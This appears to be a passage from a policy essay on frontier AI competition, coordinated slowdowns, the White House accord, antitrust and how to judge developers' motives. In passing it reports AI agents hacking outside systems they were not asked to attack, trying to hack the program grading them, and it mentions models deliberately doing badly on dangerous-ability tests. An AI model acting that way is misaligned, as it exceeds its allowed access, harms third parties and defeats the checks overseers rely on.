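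The episode shows that a leading developer will give up some weeks of work after an alarming failure, even in a race. It is much weaker evidence that the same developer would give up a year over a danger that had not yet caused damage. OpenAI itself thinks competition limits how long a company can hold back. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI was arguing for common rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress this disadvantage, but the claim is also consistent with the formal models.

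The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that competition affects some kinds of care more than others. Both companies made important promises conditional on what rivals do, but OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring and isolation, which protect its own business from its own models. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* would roughly predict this pattern, since competition mainly threatens safety work that does not pay for itself. But this is a hypothesis based on very few cases, and the next few years could easily contradict it.

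### Do safer practices spread?

Anthropic's race to the top depends on rivals copying careful practices. This seems to have happened with safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

Governments were also pushing for such frameworks, so it is hard to say how much of this was imitation. OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's, but also a month after the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In an update for the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) listed the framework as progress on the voluntary commitments it had made at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI wrote its later Frontier Governance Framework in direct response to laws. The best evidence for imitation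 therefore comes from the early period, before any law required such documents, though even then companies may have hoped to show that no law was needed.

Publishing a framework also takes little effort compared with what it may later require of a company. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework because models are reaching thresholds that were hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Weaker terms can spread in the same way as stronger ones. Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on rivals ten months after OpenAI adopted its competitor clause. It may have followed OpenAI's example, or both companies may have reached the same conclusion under the same pressure.

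Cautious releases are a more practical example. Axios reported that Anthropic had been deliberately more conservative than usual when it released its Mythos model in June 2026. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities three months later. Axios also noted that by August both companies were giving some models to selected partners first and delaying others. Similar dangers could have led them to take similar precautions without copying each other. Selected partners can still be paying customers, so a limited release costs a developer less than stopping work on its next model.

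OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 during the company's second pause, went further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modeled on the safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous for AI. If rivals adopt the practice before a law requires it, that would be better evidence for a race to the top than the frameworks are, because a company that cannot make the argument would have to delay its training.

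By mid-August, other companies had not adopted the most burdensome precaution, a pause like OpenAI's. Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, but Anthropic did not announce a pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make one necessary. That may have been true, but a company that did not want to fall two weeks behind its rivals would also have had a motive to believe it.

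## Can competing developers agree to slow down?

If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in advance to pause together after a serious security failure, neither would have lost ground to the other by pausing. An agreement can remove the fear of falling behind, which both companies have given as a reason they cannot hold back alone. But each side could gain by cheating, so the terms matter a great deal.

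### What an agreement needs

The parties first need a limit they can measure. "Develop AI responsibly" is not one, because any developer can claim to comply. The table lists four things an agreement could limit, each with a loophole.

| Limit on | How an outsider could check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train one model | Chip purchases, electricity use, training records | Find better algorithms, or split the work into smaller runs |
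| Share of computing power spent on research | Logs of what the chips are doing | Label research as customer service |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Evaluators run the tests themselves | Train the model to do badly on those tests |
| Time between generations of models | Release dates | Use new models internally without releasing them |

Someone also has to detect breaches, and quickly, since Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint can collapse if cheating stays hidden for too long.

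The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it. In Abraham and colleagues' payoff table, with a catastrophe cost of 1, a developer facing a restrained rival gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If an agreement adds a fine for racing, the expected fine is its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

- If the expected fine is above 1, racing against a restrained rival no longer pays. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.
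- If it is above 2, a developer does better to hold back even when its rival races, because racing then earns less than 5 − 2 = 3, the payoff from holding back.

An expected fine of 2 requires an actual fine of 4 if inspectors catch half of all cheaters, and 20 if they catch one in ten. A fine of 20 is twice the value of arriving first, and a company that had bet everything on winning could not pay it. A ban on selling any model built in breach of the agreement might work better, because it removes the commercial reward. The ban would not deter a developer that wanted the model mainly to build the next one.

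The agreement also has to include every developer who could take the lead while it lasts, so a company three years behind can stay out of a one-year agreement without doing much harm.

### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories seem to be describing a prisoner's dilemma that they themselves face.

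In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it, while training and technical progress continued. He called this pacing and gave two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

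Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own judgement, and he acknowledged that the break-in did minimal economic damage. He also argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

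His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
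3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

The first step provides verification and has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The second step would set the limit. Without it, embedded evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping its own promises, but those promises might let it go as fast as it liked.

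Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". This is true of their relative positions if everyone slows down equally. But an equal slowdown suits the leader best, because the company in second place would stay there. Followers might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to the leader's safety research or a looser limit until they caught up.

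Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the same day. Whether or not they were sincere, their statements of support did not set a limit or a starting date, as an agreement would need to.

The second step also depended on a government that did not want to take it. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and Sacks had already argued that slowing down would help China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" and reported that Trump had promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

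### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI in general, not just AI far beyond human ability, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia.

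The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
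2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking were a response to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

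The fourth layer may matter more than it seems. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A better internal team does little good if executives ignore it. A direct route to independent directors at least gives the team someone else to tell, although those directors also have a duty to look after the business.

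The accord lacks most of what an agreement to slow down would need. It sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply with all four layers while developing AI twice as fast. The third layer is a form of verification, but each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's own board. Banks have similar layers of control, but regulators can fine them or close them down, whereas the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Singh (2026) reported in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document* that he also called it "almost like a Constitution".

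The accord could still be useful. A company that publicly claims to have independent audits it does not have risks a lawsuit for deception. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That statement will make it awkward for any of them to oppose such a law later. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done.

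### Proposals for binding rules

In November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation and outlined five principles. Three would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would stop AI development from becoming "full recursive self-improvement" and slow the pace at the frontier generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken some first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

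Risk assessments, audits and evaluators give outsiders information, and the accord already contains weaker versions of some of them. The two principles about speed go well beyond the accord. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law could also punish violations and bind every developer in the country, including unwilling ones.

The hard part is writing a limit on the pace of AI development that a regulator could measure. AI already helps build its successors, so a ban on "full" recursive self-improvement would have to define the point at which AI stops helping researchers and starts replacing them. A law requiring people to approve every major training run would be easy to check, but approval would become a formality once those people could no longer follow what the AI had done. A cap on the computing power that AI agents may use for research would be harder to reduce to a formality, but inspectors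 would need to see inside the data centres to enforce it.

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of rule. Its shared safety checks and safety cases for training runs would let a developer proceed as soon as it can show its system is safe, but not before.

A strict gate would produce what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, because capabilities could advance only as fast as safety research allowed. It would also reward a company for good safety work, whereas a uniform speed limit holds back careful and careless developers alike. However, somebody must judge the evidence, and developers who judge their own will approve it whenever they are in a hurry. A speed limit is cruder, but it may be the better choice while nobody knows how safe a new system is, because it does not depend on that knowledge.

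### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the case against a slowdown agreement runs as follows:

1. Competitors normally decide separately what to charge, how much to produce and when to release something better. Each works hard for its customers because it might lose them to another.
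2. If competitors agree to produce less, that pressure disappears. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in themselves, without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm.
3. An agreement to delay better products looks much like an agreement to restrict output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.
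4. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. If competition itself was harmful, the engineers had to persuade Congress of that.

Courts usually weigh the benefits of common safety standards against any harm to competition, so developers can share a method for testing models at fairly low legal risk. Courts also generally protect joint lobbying for a law, even one that would reduce competition. An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date would carry much more legal risk.

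Amodei expected this problem. He wrote in September that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between companies, and he asked for a narrow waiver for discussions of safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, because companies can do most safety work without an agreement with a rival, but they need one to set a common limit on speed.

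A waiver's effect would depend on its form. The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. The companies could then compare their unreleased capabilities or discuss a schedule with less fear of prosecution. But customers could still sue, and those who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Only an exemption passed by Congress would reliably protect the companies from those suits.

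On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they allege that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They also cite the July statement as an earlier stage of the coordination. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged offence as a public agreement to "pace the frontier".

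The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint", which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Both sides therefore say they are worried about catastrophe, but the formal models give little support to the idea that separate decisions will prevent one, since each company bears only part of the harm it risks.

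The companies had not commented when Huamani reported the suit the next day. Cases of this kind often take years. The plaintiffs will first have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. Courts require more than evidence that rivals acted alike, and the three executives who publicly endorsed Amodei's essay did not agree with him on a limit or a date by doing so. It may also be hard to show that customers have lost anything, because OpenAI announced a large set of new products, including a personal assistant, eleven days after the suit.

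Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers will now worry about anyone discussing schedules with a rival, which a slowdown would require. The companies may also find the legal risk convenient, because it lets them support a slowdown in public and explain why they can't arrange one.

An exemption passed by Congress would remove most of this risk, but companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily discuss prices too. Regulators could instead issue guidance on which safety talks are lawful, though guidance could not make an agreement on speed lawful if the statute forbids it.

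A law that set the pace of development directly would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would obey it without needing to promise its rivals anything.

### Talks between the United States and China

No domestic law binds a foreign competitor. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that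 the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it does not slow anyone down. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, the Chinese government might think the United States had ordered the attack. A quick and credible explanation could stop it from retaliating.

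Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It is hard to know how much the agreement means, given that Trump publicly opposed global rules the same day.

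The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This principle covers how armies use AI and leaves both countries free to develop it as fast as they can. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether an officer considered a target for ten minutes or pressed a button because the software recommended it.

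### What states could verify

The history of nuclear testing suggests that states find it easiest to agree to limit activities they can observe from a distance. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each side could detect such tests without entering the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

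The largest data centres are the easiest part of AI development to observe. A site with 100,000 advanced chips, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph such a site, and its power supply is hard to hide. Governments can also count the most advanced chips, because only a few companies make them.

Observing what the chips are doing is much harder. The same data centre can run existing models for customers one day and train a new one the next, so verifying a limit on training would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside it. Either could expose commercial and military secrets, so even a government that intended to comply might refuse them. The countries could instead agree to cap the number of large data centres they build. A cap would be easy to verify, but it would also restrict ordinary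 uses of AI, and it would become less effective as developers learned to do more with each chip.

### Does restraint by some only help the rest?

The usual objection to a slowdown in the United States is that China would catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers are nine months ahead and slow down to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead lasts 18 months, during which the Americans make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine extra months for safety work. If they slow to three-quarters speed instead, the lead lasts 36 months, but the extra time is still nine months. The size of the lead therefore determines the total extra time, which developers can use quickly or slowly.

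Controls on chip exports can enlarge the allowance. If they cut Chinese progress to 80% of full speed, American developers working at half speed would stay ahead for 30 months and gain 15 months. This is why Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China. But the controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and a Chinese official could easily take that as evidence that the Americans meant to win the race rather than end it. On the other hand, the controls might make China more willing to bargain if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections.

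The calculation assumes the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. In practice, followers learn from the leader's publications and released models, so a slower leader probably slows them too, though how much is uncertain. The calculation also assumes the follower is trying to overtake the leader. If China is mainly spreading existing AI through its economy, as some evidence suggests, the United States would give up less by slowing down than the calculation implies.

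The objection is much weaker against a short slowdown by one country than against a long one. A country that is nine months ahead can spend three of those months on safety and still lead by six. The United States could therefore begin with a limited slowdown of its own companies before reaching any agreement with China, provided its estimate of the lead was roughly right.

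## What counts as evidence of a developer's motive?

A reputation for care helps a profit-seeking company attract customers and staff, and makes legislators less likely to restrain it. A frontier developer that publishes a safety policy or delays a model may therefore be benefit-driven, or it may want market capture and find that caution helps it get there. Its conduct is evidence of motive only if developers with one of these motives would be more likely to behave that way than developers with the other.

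### What talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests are similar to the speaker's. If their interests differ, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more informative the report can be.

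Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger of a new model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, while the developer wants them 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed any exact figure it was given, the developer would always understate the danger. But the developer can credibly say "high" when the danger is above 0.7 and "low" when it is below. The regulator then sets restrictions at 0.85 or 0.35, the middle of each range. At a danger of 0.7, the developer would like restrictions of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the developer wanted restrictions 0.25 lower or more, the regulator could learn nothing about the danger from what it said.

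A developer's statement about its own motive is weak evidence, because a developer wants the public to believe it is benefit-driven whether or not it is. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, gives a standard example of talk that conveys nothing, in which the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth.

Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the people who write a company's ethical principles may honestly report their own intentions. The principles can still be "completely useless" for predicting what the company will do if nothing inside it or in its market makes it follow them.

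Statements are more informative when the speaker stands to lose something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A blog post is close to cheap talk, while a share prospectus is closer to verifiable disclosure because investors can sue over false statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noticed that Anthropic's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. When a prospectus conflicts with a developer's other statements on a matter of business, the prospectus deserves more weight.

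In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which are precise enough to be wrong and which outsiders can test against evidence. Their examples of developers' statements range from a promise to follow specified rules on data use to a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". An inspector could check the first against the company's records, but it is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had broken the second.

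Brundage and colleagues recommended ten ways to support developers' claims, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. A developer that says it devotes a fifth of its computing power to safety could use such measurements to prove it. They also accepted that some important claims cannot be verified. Claims about motive are among these, so outsiders have to infer motive from claims they can check.

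### When an action separates the two kinds

An action can reveal a motive that talk cannot if an insincere actor would not find the action worth imitating. The classic account of such costly signals is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which concerns employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant is. His later *Signaling, Screening, and Information* describes two groups of workers, one of which needs less money and effort to get an education. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $100,000, and costs able students $60,000 and the rest $120,000. Only the able students will get one, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if the students learned nothing useful.

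The same reasoning gives a test for developers. Let C be what an action costs a developer, and G what it gains if the public concludes that it is benefit-driven. It will take the action if G is larger than C. The action therefore separates the two kinds of developer if

- C < G for the benefit-driven developer, and
- C > G for the market-driven one.

Suppose that delaying a release for more safety testing would lose either developer $3 billion in sales but earn it a reputation for care worth $2 billion. The market-driven developer would not delay, because the lost sales outweigh the gain in reputation. The benefit-driven developer also values the lower risk to the public at $1.5 billion, so it would delay because the total benefit is $3.5 billion.

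If the reputation were worth $4 billion, both companies would delay, so the delay would not help us tell them apart. At $1 billion neither would, although one of them cares about the public. A delay distinguishes them only when the reputation is worth between $1.5 billion and $3 billion. It is good for safety if customers and governments come to value it more, but a sacrifice that once distinguished a careful company may then become ordinary marketing, which makes motives harder to judge.

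*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a worse possibility in its discussion of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from a reputation for restraint than a restrained state does, because it can exploit its advantage later. A company bent on market capture could be in the same position if public trust led to light regulation and then dominance. If the reputation were worth $5 billion to that company and $2 billion to the benefit-driven one, any delay expensive enough to deter the first would also deter the second.

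### Four ways to pay

The timing of a cost also matters. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, sorted costly signals into four kinds in *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies can reveal their intentions about AI:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that will be costly to break, such as a promise to test every model before release.
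- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start whatever happens later. A testing facility is an example.
- **Installment costs** continue into the future, as when a developer keeps paying for checks on how it uses its chips.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the developer can recover them later, depending on what it does. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

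Patell and Guest find that sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint when the prize for cheating is very large, because an aggressive actor will accept those costs to win it. Reducible costs seem to be better signals. For instance, a developer could deposit $10 billion with a third party and get it back only if it kept its promise. This would be cheap for a developer that meant to keep the promise and expensive for one that did not.

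A commitment can also be so strong that it no longer reveals the developer's motive. In Patell and Guest's simplest model of tied hands, if the penalty for cheating is at least as large as the gain, actors who would behave well without it and actors who wouldn't both make the promise and keep it. Outsiders then get the behaviour they want but can't tell the two kinds of actor apart, and the same would be true of a good legal commitment.

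Outsiders can also misjudge how much a developer gives up to send a signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about such sacrifices differently from governments. A developer may also sacrifice less by pausing than it appears to, as OpenAI perhaps did with its second pause, during a shortage of computing power.

### How much should one change one's mind?

Few signals separate the two kinds of developer perfectly, and for the rest probability theory gives a measure of what they are worth. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be benefit-driven or market-driven. The developer has made a pledge that 80% of benefit-driven developers would keep and 40% of market-driven ones would keep. These numbers are again invented. If it keeps the pledge, the probability that it is benefit-driven is

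(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

Only the ratio of 80 to 40 matters here, so a pledge kept by 40% and 20% would have the same effect. A sceptic who began at 10% would end at about 18%, so two people can interpret the same event correctly and still disagree.

Breaking the pledge would be stronger evidence than keeping it. Twenty per cent of benefit-driven developers and 60% of market-driven ones would break it, so a broken pledge would lower the probability that a developer is benefit-driven from a half to a quarter.

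Merely making a pledge is much weaker evidence. If every developer makes it, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 50%. If 98% of benefit-driven and 95% of market-driven developers make it, the estimate rises to 50.8%. A refusal would be more informative, lowering the estimate to 29%. The voluntary frameworks that sixteen companies promised at Seoul are close to the case where nearly every developer makes the pledge.

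It can also be hard to say whether a developer has kept a pledge. The newsletter Obsolete reported that when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, it may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, which concerned ASL-4, a level in its safety policy. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its page of past versions, but the page did not highlight it. A developer can usually avoid breaking a promise if it can change the promise before it falls due.

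A second piece of favourable evidence counts in full only if it is independent of the first. Two independent kept pledges of the kind described would raise the estimate to 80%, but if the company kept both because the same large customer insisted, the second adds almost nothing.

### Kinds of evidence

The table applies these tests to the evidence that people usually cite. The third column gives the reason for caution in each case.

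| Evidence | Suggests | How the other kind of developer could produce it | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | benefit-driven | It costs nothing to write | Specific promises that outsiders can check |
| Safety publications | benefit-driven | They attract staff and customers | Results that embarrass the company or help its rivals |
| Support for regulation | benefit-driven | The rule may burden rivals more, or replace a stricter one | The rule would soon restrict the company's own plans |
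| Delayed release | benefit-driven | It avoids a scandal or saves scarce chips | A long delay while rivals sell similar models |
| Refused contract | benefit-driven | It pleases staff and other customers | A large contract, refused in private |
| Irrevocable transfer of control | benefit-driven | Founders may keep real power by another route | The new holders have no financial stake and can overrule management |
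| Lobbying that contradicts public statements | market-driven | A weak bill may be the best one that can pass | The company asks for less than legislators would accept |
| Departures of safety staff | market-driven | People also leave because of exhaustion or better offers | Several well-informed people leave and give the same reason |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard it is to estimate the financial cost of a refusal. Patell and Guest mention that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had won military awards with a ceiling of $200 million, which is small beside Anthropic's revenue. Being labeled a supply-chain risk threatened far more business. Hours after the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. But the refusal also brought in customers. The writer Jooyeol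 Kim, citing the *Guardian*, notes that Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store.

The evidence about Anthropic's motive depends on what it expected when it refused. An unforeseen surge in downloads does not make the decision less of a sacrifice. Anthropic could probably foresee that many of its staff would approve, but it is less clear whether it foresaw the scale of the retaliation. On balance, the refusal is fairly good evidence that the company will give up some business for a principle. OpenAI's deal is weaker evidence in the other direction, because a benefit-driven developer could think that the military would use some developer's model and that its own would be the safest.

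A delayed release may also be weak evidence of a developer's motive. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking ability. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. A market-driven developer might have done the same, since it would not want criminals to use its product against its own customers. Its reasons for waiting would weaken once a rival started selling a similar model, so a delay beyond that point would be stronger evidence.

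Lobbying can be more revealing than public statements, because the company does not expect the public to see it. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden parts of state law and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government would have to prove too much to win such a case. He said the provision looked like a choice to put business interests first.

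Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. He also said that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left all state and federal regulation unconstrained, and he promised clearer wording on which powers states would keep. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The draft is therefore evidence against Anthropic, but how much it counts depends on whether a stronger bill could have passed. The company also changed its position after criticism.

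Staff who resign in protest often give up pay and shares, and they know things that outsiders do not. But a resignation is mainly evidence of what the employee believes. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, Amodei, its chief executive, told Anderson Cooper that Coxon was not primarily worried about Anthropic itself. So8res (2026) reports in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Coxon disavowed this account almost immediately. One resignation from a large company is weak evidence of its motive, but if Amodei misdescribed the reason for this one, outsiders have a reason to discount his other descriptions of the company's conduct.

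### Did Anthropic give up revenue and part of its lead?

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. As support, he linked to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

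Calvin listed nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's stated concern about speed:

1. It had set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power.
3. Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spent heavily on computing power to accelerate AI research.
5. It had dropped its commitment to pause alone.
6. It had created a second, weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally.
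7. It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this.
8. After the White House accord, it had commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It had circulated the draft bill.

Amodei answered with his own list of Anthropic's actions. The company had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos and clashed with the Department of War. It had also backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, published long safety reports and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said these costly choices "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list. He called the first four of Calvin's items ordinary business that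 predated his call for pacing, defended the next two as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

Many items on both lists do little to show which hypothesis is right. A market-driven company would buy chips and automate its research, and so would a benefit-driven one that believed it had to lead. Amodei is right that those items follow from the strategy Anthropic has always stated, so they are better evidence against the strategy than against his sincerity. Some of the evidence on his side also fits a market-driven company, since long safety reports help recruitment and export controls hold back Chinese competitors.

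Cases where Anthropic's stated mission conflicted with its business are more telling. Refusing to sell to Chinese companies gave up revenue, though it also suited a company that wants influence in Washington. The gift of stock is potentially the largest sacrifice, since 5% of the company would be worth about $75 billion at the valuation in November's share sale. The gift suggests Anthropic is willing to give up wealth, but it did not slow the company down or reduce its lead, and a company about to sell shares to the public also benefits from looking generous. The letter to Congress is stronger evidence against Anthropic than the chip deals are. Anthropic's mission includes warning the public about AI, yet it gave legislators a reassuring explanation of an alarming event, at least until others objected.

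Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list had substantial costs, and he does not think they were schemes. But he thinks other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of these choices. If so, those choices are weaker evidence of its motives, because a market-driven company under the same pressure would have done the same. He does not say in his summary which choices he means, so readers cannot check this judgement either.

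Both lists also come from people with a case to make. When a company makes thousands of decisions a year, both the company and its critics can find nine that support their view of its motives. A fairer test would include every decision above a certain size and record what each option was expected to earn before the company chose. Anthropic could make Amodei's claim verifiable by showing an outside assessor its revenue forecasts from before the Mythos delay. For now, the record supports the claim about revenue better than the claim about "substantial chunks" of its lead, since revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which would be hard to explain if the company had surrendered much of its lead.

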